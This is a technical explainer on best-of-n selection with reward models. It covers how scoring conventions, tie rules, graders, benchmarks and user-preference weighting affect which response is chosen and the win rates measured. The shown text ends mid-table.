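# Best-of-n selection with reward models, and how scoring choices bias measured win rates

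## What best-of-n selection is and how it is measured

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better output from a language model without changing the model. A language model takes a text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. It builds the response piece by piece, with an element of chance at each step, so the same prompt yields different responses on different runs, and some are better than others. Best-of-n draws n of them, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The procedure has four steps:

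1. Take a prompt x and a language model whose parameters stay fixed throughout.
2. Draw n responses y₁, …, yₙ from the model, each independently of the others. Together they form the candidate pool.
3. Compute a score r(x, yᵢ) for every response in the pool.
4. Return the response with the highest score.

The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on preference data to assign one number to a prompt and response. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model by a single property: for a fixed prompt, responses with higher scores are preferable to responses with lower ones. Under this definition, scores for different prompts need not be comparable. Generating n responses takes roughly n times as much computing time as generating one. A larger n raises the expected score of the selected response, but not necessarily its quality. Selecting too hard on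 an imperfect score can lower quality, an effect known as overoptimisation.

Recent papers still cite *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) for the definition of best-of-n. The OpenAI group wanted to produce summaries of Reddit posts that people would prefer to the ones in their dataset. They mainly used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that its responses earn higher scores. As a simpler alternative, they used best-of-n, sampling N summaries at temperature 0.7 (temperature sets how random the sampling is), scoring them with the reward model and keeping the one with the highest score. They tried values of N from 8 to 512, showed some of the selected summaries to human labelers, and trained later reward models on the labelers' judgments.

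They also used best-of-n to test metrics. If a metric tracks quality, people should like the summaries it ranks highest. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older metric based on word overlap with a human-written summary. With pools of up to 2,048 summaries, human preference for the selected summaries peaked at a smaller pool size under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower rate.

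Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used best-of-n in *WebGPT*, a version of the language model GPT-3 fine-tuned to search the web through a text browser and answer, with references, questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Their best version drew 64 answers from a model with 175 billion parameters and returned the one that the reward model ranked highest, a procedure they also called rejection sampling. People preferred these answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning using the same reward model, people preferred its answers to the same baseline 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little improvement over best-of-n alone. One explanation the researchers offer is that 64 attempts visit many more web pages than one, and the reward model scores the results with the benefit of hindsight.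 They also found that a moderate number of answers used a given computing budget efficiently: 4 for their smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

Developers still use best-of-n selection to answer questions, but they also use it to make training data. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *BrowserAgent* (2025) calls widely adopted, they sample several outputs for each input, keep the best and train the model on them. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the most common way to build preference data is to sample several responses from one model and have a person, a reward model or another language model pick a preferred and a dispreferred one. Researchers still use best-of-n selection to test reward models, too. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, draws between 8 and 128 solutions to each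 mathematics problem in the MATH500 set and reports how often the highest-scoring solution is correct.

### Scores learned from comparisons

Annotators who would struggle to write an ideal answer can often say which of two answers is better, so reward models are usually trained on comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the output of many language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma" and another named Cyril Ramaphosa, with a caution that political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The dataset records this preference, and the reward model has to learn to assign numerical scores from many such preferences.

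To get from verdicts to numbers, developers assume a formula that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, writing r(a) for r(x, a),

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 73%, two points about 88%, and three points about 95%. Training maximises the average of log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons, which makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that could already summarise, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained the whole model on this objective. Nakano and colleagues did much the same, and counted a tie as a 50% chance for each answer.

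Now add a constant c to the score of every response to one prompt. The difference between any two of them becomes

(r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b).

The constant c cancels, so the predicted probabilities and the fit to the data don't change, and no number of comparisons can determine c. Liu and colleagues express this by saying that only reward differences are identifiable. They state this for a shift of all rewards by the same amount, but the same algebra allows a different c for every prompt, because each comparison pairs two responses to one prompt.

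Raw scores therefore can't be compared across prompts. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question 2.0 and 1.0, and two answers to a tax question 5.0 and 4.8. The model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored cooking answer about 73% of the time and the higher-scored tax answer about 55% of the time. The scores don't show whether the tax answer at 5.0 is better than the cooking answer at 2.0. Subtracting 4 from both tax scores would leave both predictions unchanged, but the higher-scored tax answer would then have a score of 1.0, below the cooking answer's 2.0.

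In practice one network scores all prompts, so each prompt gets a definite offset. These offsets may well follow a pattern, but that pattern does not come from the comparisons. Developers sometimes set a zero point by hand. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished reward model so that the human-written reference summaries in their dataset scored 0 on average, which makes a positive score readable as "above the average reference". The shift changes every score by the same amount, so the offsets between individual posts remain.

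Unlike the zero, the size of a point has meaning within one Bradley–Terry model, because doubling all the scores would change the predicted probabilities. But two separately trained models may use different units. Liu and colleagues describe an extension in which each annotator has a consistency parameter β and the probability of preferring a to b is sigmoid(β(r(a) − r(b))). Suppose the true gap between two responses is 2. Annotators with β = 1 choose the better response 88% of the time, and a plain Bradley–Terry model trained on their verdicts learns a gap of 2. Annotators with β = 0.5 choose it 73% of the time, and a model trained on their verdicts learns a gap of 1. Both models are right about their own data and rank the pair the same way, but one point from the second model equals two points from the first.

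Best-of-n with a single reward model uses only the order of the scores within one pool, so it doesn't matter that the scores lack a fixed zero and a common unit. Any transformation that preserves the order returns the same response, which Stiennon and colleagues count among the method's advantages. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that researchers should judge reward models accordingly. They reject mean squared error because multiplying the scores by a positive constant changes the error but not the selections. Instead, they measure how often the reward model and the true order disagree about a pair of typical responses. The missing zero and common unit cause problems when someone compares scores across prompts or adds up scores from different models.

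### The win rate

Because raw scores travel so badly, evaluations of open-ended responses mostly report a win rate: the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the system's response to a baseline's. The judge is whatever decides which of two responses is better, be it a person, a language model or another reward model. The baseline is the system, or the set of existing texts, that supplies the opposing response. There also has to be a rule for ties. Sriraman and Block use the common one, which counts a tie as half a win:

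win rate = P(the judge prefers the system's response) + ½ · P(tie).

Under this rule, two equally good systems score 50% against each other. In most cases here, the baseline is a single response from the same model that generates the candidates, so any excess over 50% comes from the selection. The baseline can also come from an outside model, as in the AlpacaEval benchmark, where a strong model such as GPT-4 supplies the opposing responses.

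A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the system was compared with and how raters judged the answers. People preferred answers from the best-of-64 version of WebGPT to answers that human demonstrators wrote with the same browser 56% of the time, to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, and to single answers from its own underlying model 68% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues also removed the references from the system's answers, because Reddit users seldom cite sources, and hired new raters, who got much shorter instructions. They consider the 56% more meaningful than the 69% because both sides in that comparison supplied references and wrote in a similar style, and the detailed instructions made it clearer what the raters were comparing.

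### Selector, judge and reference quality

In such an evaluation, a selector scores the pool and picks a response, and a judge then compares that pick with the baseline's response. The selector here was a reward model, but it can also be a language model used as a grader or a weighted mix of several scores. One model could do both jobs, but we would learn very little from the result. If WebGPT's own reward model had judged the 64-answer system against single answers, the system would have won about 98% of the time regardless of the quality of its answers, because the highest of 64 scores beats one fresh score with probability 64/65 (barring ties). With human judges, its win rate was 68%.

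When Nakano and colleagues replaced human judges with a model to save money, they still kept selection and evaluation separate. They trained a second, "validation" reward model on a separate part of their comparisons, let the original model choose the answer, and recorded the validation model's score for it. Instead of drawing a new pool for each measurement, they drew one large pool of N answers, sorted it by the original model's score, and calculated how often each answer would rank first across all possible subsets of n answers. With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The top-ranked answer wins three, the next wins two, the third wins one and the lowest wins none, so the best-of-2 estimate is the sum of their validation scores weighted by 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. This estimate predicted human preference well for n up to 64. They expected it to be too high for sufficiently large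 n, because hard enough selection would eventually exploit the validation model's errors too.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also uses separate reward models for selection and judging, but with a different baseline. It samples pools of eight responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, selects one response from each pool with a newly trained reward model, and uses two independent reward models as judges. The baseline is a random pick from the same pool, whose expected score is the pool's average. Subtracting that average also solves the problem of the missing zero point, because it cancels any constant the judge adds to its scores for a given prompt.

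The selector and the judge both approximate reference quality, which is the quality one actually cares about, as measured by people, correctness checks or a trusted stand-in. On MATH500 the judge's scores nearly match reference quality, because a solution's final answer is either right or wrong. On other tasks the two differ even when the judges are human. In the main evaluations of Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Nakano and colleagues worried that their procedure favoured answers with references that raters found convincing, whether or not those references represented the evidence fairly. Adding more labelers would not fix that problem.

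Researchers disagree about whether reference quality is a number. Liu and colleagues assume that every response has a true utility, which the learned reward approximates. Sriraman and Block doubt that such a utility means much when people only supply comparisons, which show which response is better but not by how much, so they maximise the win rate instead. The two views differ less in practice than this suggests, because Sriraman and Block also distinguish the true order from the one the reward model has learned. Without some such distinction, they could not describe a selector that picks the wrong response.

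Best-of-n selection raises two questions. The first is which response a given scoring method selects from the pool. The second is how much of the measured win rate, the share of prompts on which the selected responses beat a baseline, comes from better responses and how much comes from the choice of judge, baseline and tie rule.

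## How a response is turned into a score

A selector has to turn text into something that software can rank. There are several ways to do this, and each involves conventions, such as which marker closes the text, whether to add or average, and how to count wins. Best-of-n picks the top-scoring response in a pool, so a convention matters only if it changes which response comes first. A convention can change this if it treats long responses differently from short ones, or confident grades differently from doubtful ones.

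### Scalar reward models

An ordinary reward model takes the prompt and one response as a single text and outputs one number. Software first wraps the text in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, then splits it into tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The network computes an internal representation at every token, but its output layer turns only one into the score, by convention the one at the end-of-sequence token, which closes the text. This token is used because only the last position draws on the whole text.

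Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post by the team behind that widely used reward model benchmark, describes a scoring error with one reward model. The code that shortens overlong texts cut off the end-of-sequence token and did not put it back, so the standard software could no longer find the position where it should read the score. In a candidate pool, this fault would affect only the longest responses, which would be scored from the wrong position and then compared with correctly scored short responses.

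The team was investigating a complaint about batch size, the number of texts that the software processes at once. A user had found that one model's agreement with a set of recorded preferences rose from 42.9% to 47.6% to 48.0% as the batch size went from one to two to three. The user had also applied the wrong chat template. With the right template and changes to how the code shortened texts and padded them to equal length, agreement stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% for batch sizes from 1 to 20. Another type of model had a worse fault. When the team put five copies of the same text in one batch, the scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74, so a selector using such a model could prefer one of two identical responses.

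Even for a strong, correctly built model, agreement varied with batch size, from 76.4% to 77.6%. The team considers an error of 1–3% unavoidable on most such results. On average, this model scored the preferred responses 2.6 points higher than the rejected ones. The top two scores in a large pool are often much closer than that, so small numerical errors can change which response ranks first.

The model in the complaint also shows that the sign of a score is a convention. Its developers published it as a cost model, and on this data it scored the rejected response higher than the preferred one more often than not, so selecting the highest-scoring response would more often return the worse one. Other published reward models output several numbers, and the user has to know which one is the score.

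### Grades from a language model

A general-purpose language model can act as a selector without training on comparisons. It takes grading instructions, the prompt and one response, and returns a grade. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used typical instructions, which told GPT-5 to return a single whole number from 0 to 100 based on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness.

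Before the model prints a grade, it assigns a probability to each grade it could print. The user can take the most likely grade or the average over the whole distribution, and the two can disagree. Suppose a grader gives one response a 60% chance of an 85 and a 40% chance of a 60, and gives another a 90% chance of an 80 and a 10% chance of an 85. The most likely grades are 85 and 80, so the first response wins. The averages are

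0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 60 = 75 and 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 85 = 80.5,

so the second wins. If the probabilities reflect real doubt about quality, the average is the better guide, because it takes into account the sizeable chance that the first response is poor. It also separates responses that share a most likely grade.

Some providers don't reveal the probabilities, but a user can approximate the average by grading each response several times and averaging the grades. On 500 prompts, Landesberg collected five grades per response. With single grades, at least two responses shared the top grade on 99% of the prompts. With averaged grades, this fell to 29%, and accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%, a modest gain for five times as many calls to the grader. In a simulation on the same data, most of the gain remained when the grader re-graded only the top two responses, and only when their grades were close.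 This took 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20 and reached 51.0% accuracy. Asking the grader to reason step by step before grading did not help, as accuracy fell from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts.

### Log-ratio rewards

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train a language model directly on preference pairs, most often with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The trained model can then serve as a selector together with the reference model, the version from before this training. Both models compute the probability of the response, and the score is

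r(x, y) = β · [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the trained model, π_ref the reference model and β a positive constant. The score is high when training has made the response more likely. In the theory behind DPO, the full reward also contains a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for every response in the pool, so it can't change the winner, and neither can β.

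Length can. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score is a sum over tokens too. Some users divide by the number of tokens and take the mean instead. Consider two responses, with β = 1:

| Response | Tokens | Average log-ratio per token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Long | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |

The sum selects the long response and the mean selects the short one. The sum doesn't always favour length. If both responses averaged −0.1 per token, the sums would be −1 for the short response and −4 for the long one, so the short response would win. DPO fits the sum to the preference data, so the sum is the score that corresponds to the Bradley–Terry model. Taking the mean removes the direct effect of length, but the resulting score no longer corresponds to that model.

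### Step-by-step rewards

For mathematics and other tasks with long solutions, developers also train process reward models, which score every step of a solution. The score of a step is usually an estimated probability that the step is correct, or that the solution is still on track. Best-of-n needs one number per solution, so the user has to combine the step scores. Three common rules are to take the lowest score, the product of all the scores, or the score of the last step. In this example with three solutions of three steps each, every rule selects a different one:

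| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.51** | 0.90 |
| Third | 0.90, 0.40, 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.35 | **0.98** |

The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step. If the step scores were independent probabilities, their product would be the probability that every step is correct. The product penalises long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, while three steps at 0.85 give 0.61. The last-step rule makes sense if the model was trained to score the whole solution up to that point. If it was trained to score each step by itself, the third solution wins because its final step scores well, even though that step follows a probable mistake.

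### Pairwise selectors

A pairwise selector takes a prompt and two responses and outputs which response is better, sometimes with a probability. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that some preference models directly output the quantity that a Bradley–Terry model would compute as the difference between two scores. Because a pairwise selector doesn't have to give each response its own score, its preferences can be inconsistent. For example, it can prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, which is impossible for a model that assigns each response one number.

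When the selector compares responses in pairs, the user needs a procedure that turns its verdicts into one winner. In a round robin, the selector compares every pair, and the response with the most wins comes first. In a knockout, the selector compares the responses in pairs and eliminates the losers each round until one response remains. With a running champion, the selector compares the first two responses, then compares the winner with the third, and so on to the end of the list.

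| Procedure | Comparisons | n = 4 | n = 64 | Effect of the order of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 2,016 | None, unless win counts tie |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 3 | 63 | Decides which responses meet |
| Running champion | n − 1 | 3 | 63 | Early responses need more wins |

With the circular verdicts above, a running champion always returns whichever response comes last. In the order P, Q, R, P beats Q and then loses to R. In the order Q, R, P, Q beats R and then loses to P. A round robin gives each response one win, which at least shows that there is no clear winner.

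The order of comparisons matters even without cycles, because some verdicts are wrong. Suppose the best of 64 responses wins each of its comparisons with probability 0.8, independently of the others. In a knockout it must win six times, which has a probability of 0.8⁶, or 26%. With a running champion, it must win 63 times in a row if it goes first, which has a probability of less than one in a million, but only once if it goes last. If the order is random, this method returns the best response about 6% of the time. The knockout is therefore clearly better for the same number of comparisons. A round robin is less sensitive to single errors, but it needs 32 times as many comparisons. Language models may also favour the response listed first in the prompt. Asking for each comparison in both orders counteracts this but doubles the number of comparisons.

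### Ties and weak signals inside the pool

In a March 2026 preprint, Landesberg measured how well a language model's grades work for selecting among responses. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models' answers, with four candidate responses to each prompt. Two came from Llama-3.3-70B under the same instructions, one from the same model under different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 graded each response from 0 to 100 at temperature 0. The response with the highest grade won, and ties were broken at random. The reference measure of quality was a label between 0 and 1 that an earlier evaluation project had stored with each response.

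The main measure is recovery, the selector's gain over random choice as a share of the gain from perfect selection:

recovery = (Q_selector − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random),

where each Q is the average reference quality of the responses that the selector, random choice or perfect selection returns. Take four responses with qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, an example from the same paper. Random choice yields 0.7425 on average, so perfect selection gains 0.1575. A selector that returns the best response half the time and the second best otherwise averages 0.80 and recovers about 37%. One that always returns the second best has a recovery of −27%, because it does worse than chance.

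GPT-5 recovered 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best of four responses for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice.

The usual check on a grader, its correlation with the reference labels over all prompts and responses, would have missed this. That correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. To measure how well the grades distinguish responses to the same prompt, Landesberg subtracted each pool's average from its grades and labels, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Most of the variance, 74% for the grades and 81% for the labels, lay between prompts. On some prompts, for instance, all the candidates are poor, and a grader that gives them all low grades improves its overall correlation without getting better at choosing among the four. In the extreme case, a grader could give all four responses the same grade, equal to their average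 quality. With 81% of the variance in the labels between prompts, its overall correlation would be √0.81 = 0.90, and its recovery would be zero.

Ties also reduced GPT-5's agreement with the reference labels. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct grades, and 66.5% of the pairs within a prompt had equal grades, while 16.1% had equal reference labels. When the grades and the labels both differed, they agreed on the better response 67.6% of the time. Counting every unresolved tie as half right lowers agreement to 55.2%. Some of these ties may be reasonable, since two of the four candidates came from the same model under the same instructions.

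GPT-5 gave most responses to the same prompt the same grade, even though other grades were available. This is a more likely problem than the coarse scale, which Landesberg blames. Twenty levels should be enough to separate four responses. In the paper's simulation of a noisy grader, going from a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while going down to five levels lowered it to 40.8%.

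When several responses tie for the top grade, the software must choose one to return. If it picks at random, the expected quality is the average of the tied responses. Many programs instead return the first tied response in the list. This gives the same expected quality if all candidates are independent draws from one model, because a response's position is then unrelated to its quality. But if the list always puts one model's responses first, the rule favours that model in ties.

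Rescaling the grades doesn't break ties, because equal grades stay equal. Landesberg fitted the grades to the reference labels with a curve that never reverses their order, and recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average across five graders. Adding response length to the fit broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points, but pairwise agreement with the labels fell by 3.7 points, so length wasn't a reliable sign of quality.

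Direct comparison might work better, since a grader that gives two responses an 85 may still identify the better one when it sees them together. On 7,000 matched pairs, Landesberg compared GPT-5's separate grades with its verdicts when it read both responses together. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On the 3,662 pairs where the grades tied but the labels did not, pairwise judging gave a verdict on almost all and was right 78.5% of the time. The 61.2% is somewhat too high as an estimate for similar responses, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response that was easy to spot. It is also a result for best-of-2, where one comparison is enough to select a response.

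The advantage disappeared in a stricter best-of-4 test, in which the grader compared all six pairs in each pool:

| Grader | Prompts | Recovery, separate grades | Recovery, round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The round robin also used more than twice as many tokens. These results are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, because GPT-5's separate grades recovered 79.8% here and only 21.0% in the main test. That difference is much larger than the one between the two methods. With 40 prompts, the sample may be unrepresentative. A larger comparison on 3,741 prompts favoured pairwise judging, by 51.3% to 20.7%, but almost none of those prompts had verdicts on all six pairs. The study shows that separate grades can fail to reflect a preference that the grader is able to express, but it doesn't settle whether a round robin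 selects better responses from a pool of four.

Landesberg also gave five other graders the same sample of 500 prompts, and four of them had a higher recovery than GPT-5 had in the main test:

| Grader | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
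| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every grader's overall correlation is higher than its within-prompt correlation, but the amount of useful signal varies greatly between graders. The 21.0% figure comes from one grader on one set of pools. GPT-5.2, the newest of the five graders, recovered more than three times as much.

Correlation and recovery also depend on which responses are in the pool. Landesberg's main analysis left out a fifth response to each prompt that was written to be bad. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the grader was no better at telling the original four apart. Recovery rises because random choice now sometimes returns the bad response, so merely avoiding it counts as a gain. If a response of quality 0.10 is added to the example with qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, random choice among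 the five averages 0.614. A selector that rejects the bad response and picks at random among the others averages 0.7425, a recovery of 45%, compared with zero on the original four.

The exact figures warrant caution, partly because the paper is a single-author preprint. It takes the stored labels as given, and Landesberg acknowledges that they only approximate quality, so recovery measures agreement with whatever process produced them. The candidates also came from several set-ups, while ordinary best-of-n draws them all from one. In a pilot with fresh draws from one model, recovery was just 2.2%, but the pilot covered only 24 prompts and used GPT-5.2's grades as reference quality. The argument about correlation is more secure because it follows from the definitions: agreement about which prompts get good answers can't help a selector choose between answers to the same prompt. In a second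 test on mathematics problems, with labels that record whether each answer is correct, recovery was again only 30%.

### Testing selectors on the choice they have to make

A test of a selector should therefore use several responses to the same prompt, similar in quality to those the selector will face in use, and check which one it returns. Several benchmarks do part of this. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly gives the reward model four responses to a prompt, one correct and three wrong, and counts how often the correct one scores highest. Guessing yields 25%, compared with 50% in a test on pairs. The 1,865 prompts cover areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The best model averaged 77.2% when the benchmark appeared.

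In this test, a language model used as a grader can either name the best of the four responses or rate each one separately from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues report whichever method works better for each model. They found that separate ratings often tie, so they give the grader half a point if the correct response shares the top rating with one other, a third of a point if it shares with two, and a quarter if all four tie. These fractions are the correct response's chances of being picked if ties are broken at random.

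A reward model is sometimes right to give two responses the same score. One part of the benchmark contains questions with many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well on it, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. In best-of-n selection, a tie between equally good responses doesn't reduce the quality of the one selected.

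Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts results in use. They drew 16 responses per prompt from one language model, on seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, and used 113 reward models to select from them. The reward models' average scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results as best-of-16 selectors. The benchmark is therefore good at ranking reward models, but a selector with a high score may recover less from a pool of similar responses. On 300 of the benchmark's prompts, Landesberg measured a recovery of 86.7% from separate grades, compared with 21.0% on the Chatbot Arena pools.

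*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, sets a similar task. A reward model passes an item only if it ranks the winning response above every loser in the list. This is harder than judging pairs because a single mistake fails the item. If a model judged each pair correctly 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would rank the winner above all of three losers only 51% of the time. On the benchmark's helpfulness questions, GPT-4o judged 81.5% of the pairs correctly but passed 63.9% of the lists. When Zhou and colleagues had reward models select from five responses on other tests, list results generally predicted performance better than pair results did.

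In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied how much accuracy on pairs reveals about selection, using an artificial setting where they could measure reference quality exactly. They trained ten reward models on copies of the same data with different shares of the preferences reversed, then treated each in turn as the true reward model and used the other nine to select responses. They measured success under best-of-n as the gain from selecting with the imperfect model divided by the gain from selecting with the true one, which is the same quantity as recovery.

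Pairwise accuracy and this measure had a rank correlation of 0.75. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, which seems too harsh for a correlation of that size. More usefully, they found that reward models with similar accuracy could differ considerably in how well they selected responses. A developer can use pairwise accuracy to discard bad reward models, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two good ones. Using five responses per prompt in the test instead of two improved the prediction a little. For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew.

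Pairwise accuracy may be the better guide when choosing a reward model for training. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used nine reward models to choose training examples for the same language model, trained one version per reward model with DPO, and had people compare the results in 12,190 votes. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these votes better than any other measure they tried, including those based on correct answers. Their benchmark also includes 2,555 prompts for testing selection, each with 32 responses labelled correct or incorrect. These pools are closer to best-of-n selection than pairs of answers from different models are, because all the responses to a prompt are sampled attempts at the same problem.

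## How the user's preference decides which response is chosen

For most prompts, the best response depends on the user. One user wants a thorough answer and another wants two sentences, whereas a correct solution to a mathematics problem is correct for everyone. A selector therefore needs information about what the user wants, and developers provide it in four main ways. They can score several qualities separately and combine the scores using weights that reflect the user's priorities. They can train a single reward model on everyone's comparisons, which gives all users the same score. They can learn a vector of numbers for each user from that person's earlier choices. Or they can give a grader a rubric, which is a written list of what the user wants.

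### Weights on several qualities

Suppose K reward models each score one quality, such as helpfulness or brevity. The usual way to combine them, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, also take as their starting point, is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + … + w_K · r_K(x, y),

where the preference weights w₁, …, w_K are non-negative and sum to one. Best-of-n returns the response with the highest sum. Nothing needs retraining when the weights change, so two users can get different responses from the same pool.

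Take a pool of four responses with standardised scores, which have an average of zero and the same spread for each quality:

| Response | Helpfulness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.46 | −1.62 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| C | −0.73 | 0.97 |
| D | −1.10 | 0.65 |

A is long and very helpful, C is short and not very helpful, and B lies between them. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on brevity, A scores higher than B when

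1.46w − 1.62(1 − w) > 0.37w, which means w > 1.62/2.71 ≈ 0.60.

By the same calculation, B beats C when w > 0.97/2.07 ≈ 0.47. So A wins when the weight on helpfulness is above about 0.60, B wins between 0.47 and 0.60, and C wins below that. D never wins, because C beats it on both qualities. Two users get different responses only if a threshold lies between their weights. Users with weights of 0.65 and 0.95 both get A, but a user with 0.58 gets B and a user with 0.62 gets A.

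Reward scores have no fixed zero point, but this doesn't affect which response wins here, because adding a constant to every brevity score changes all four sums by the same amount. The unit does matter, because doubling every brevity score would shift the thresholds.

Choosing by weighted sum can exclude a sensible compromise at every weight. Suppose B had a brevity score of −0.40 instead of 0.00, with the other scores unchanged. B would still be more helpful than C and shorter than A, so no response would beat it on both qualities. But B would have a higher weighted sum than A only when w is below 0.53, and a higher one than C only when w is above 0.55. No weight satisfies both conditions, so B would never be chosen.

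In a plot of helpfulness against brevity, a weighted sum can only select responses on the edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. At B's level of helpfulness, the straight line from A to C passes through a brevity of −0.33. If B's brevity were −0.40, B would lie below that line, and no weighted sum with positive weights would select it. A user who dislikes extremes might still want B. Comparing each response's lower score and selecting the highest would return B, because its lower score would be −0.40 and the others' would be −0.73 or less. However, that rule depends on the zero point of each scale, and adding 3 to every brevity score would make A the winner.

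Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that users often struggle to choose the weights, for example when balancing honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness for a question about a sensitive political topic. They train a small network to predict the weights from the prompt. To get training targets, they use every reward model to score each response that people preferred, then convert the scores into weights with a softmax, which gives higher scores larger weights.

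This makes the weights depend on the arbitrary zero points. With the softmax's temperature set to 1, scores of 3 and 1 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the second reward model scored every response two points higher, both weights would be 0.50. The method also adapts the weights to the prompt but not to the user who enters it.

### One reward for everyone

Most reward models receive a prompt and a response but no information about the user, although their training data come from many annotators who want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They proved that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting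 theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response.

The Borda count registers how many people prefer a response but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and slightly prefer an answer without this information, by 1 point of utility. The other 20% need it and prefer the answer that includes it by 10 points. Including it raises average utility by

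0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points.

If everyone picks the answer they prefer, the data show only that 80% of choices favour leaving out the information about the grant. The reward model then scores the answer without it about 1.4 points higher, and best-of-n returns that answer to every user, including those who needed the grant.

More anonymous comparisons wouldn't help, because they can't distinguish this case from one in which the low-income users preferred the fuller answer by only 2 points. The recorded choices would be identical, but average utility would then favour leaving the information out. Noisy choices give some evidence of how strongly people feel, because people choose more consistently when the gap is large, but the evidence is weak. If these users chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, 58% of choices would still favour leaving the information out. *Direct Alignment with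 Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that without information about the annotators, no method can learn the ranking by average reward under any continuous model of how people choose, and shows that DPO also ranks responses by Borda count.

The ranking also depends on which responses the annotators compared. Suppose 55% of users put a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 45% put a weight of 0.2 on it, and they compare all pairs from the pool of A to D equally often:

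| Response | Rank for the 55% | Rank for the 45% | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 55% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 52% |
| C | 3 | 1 | 63% |
| D | 4 | 2 | 30% |

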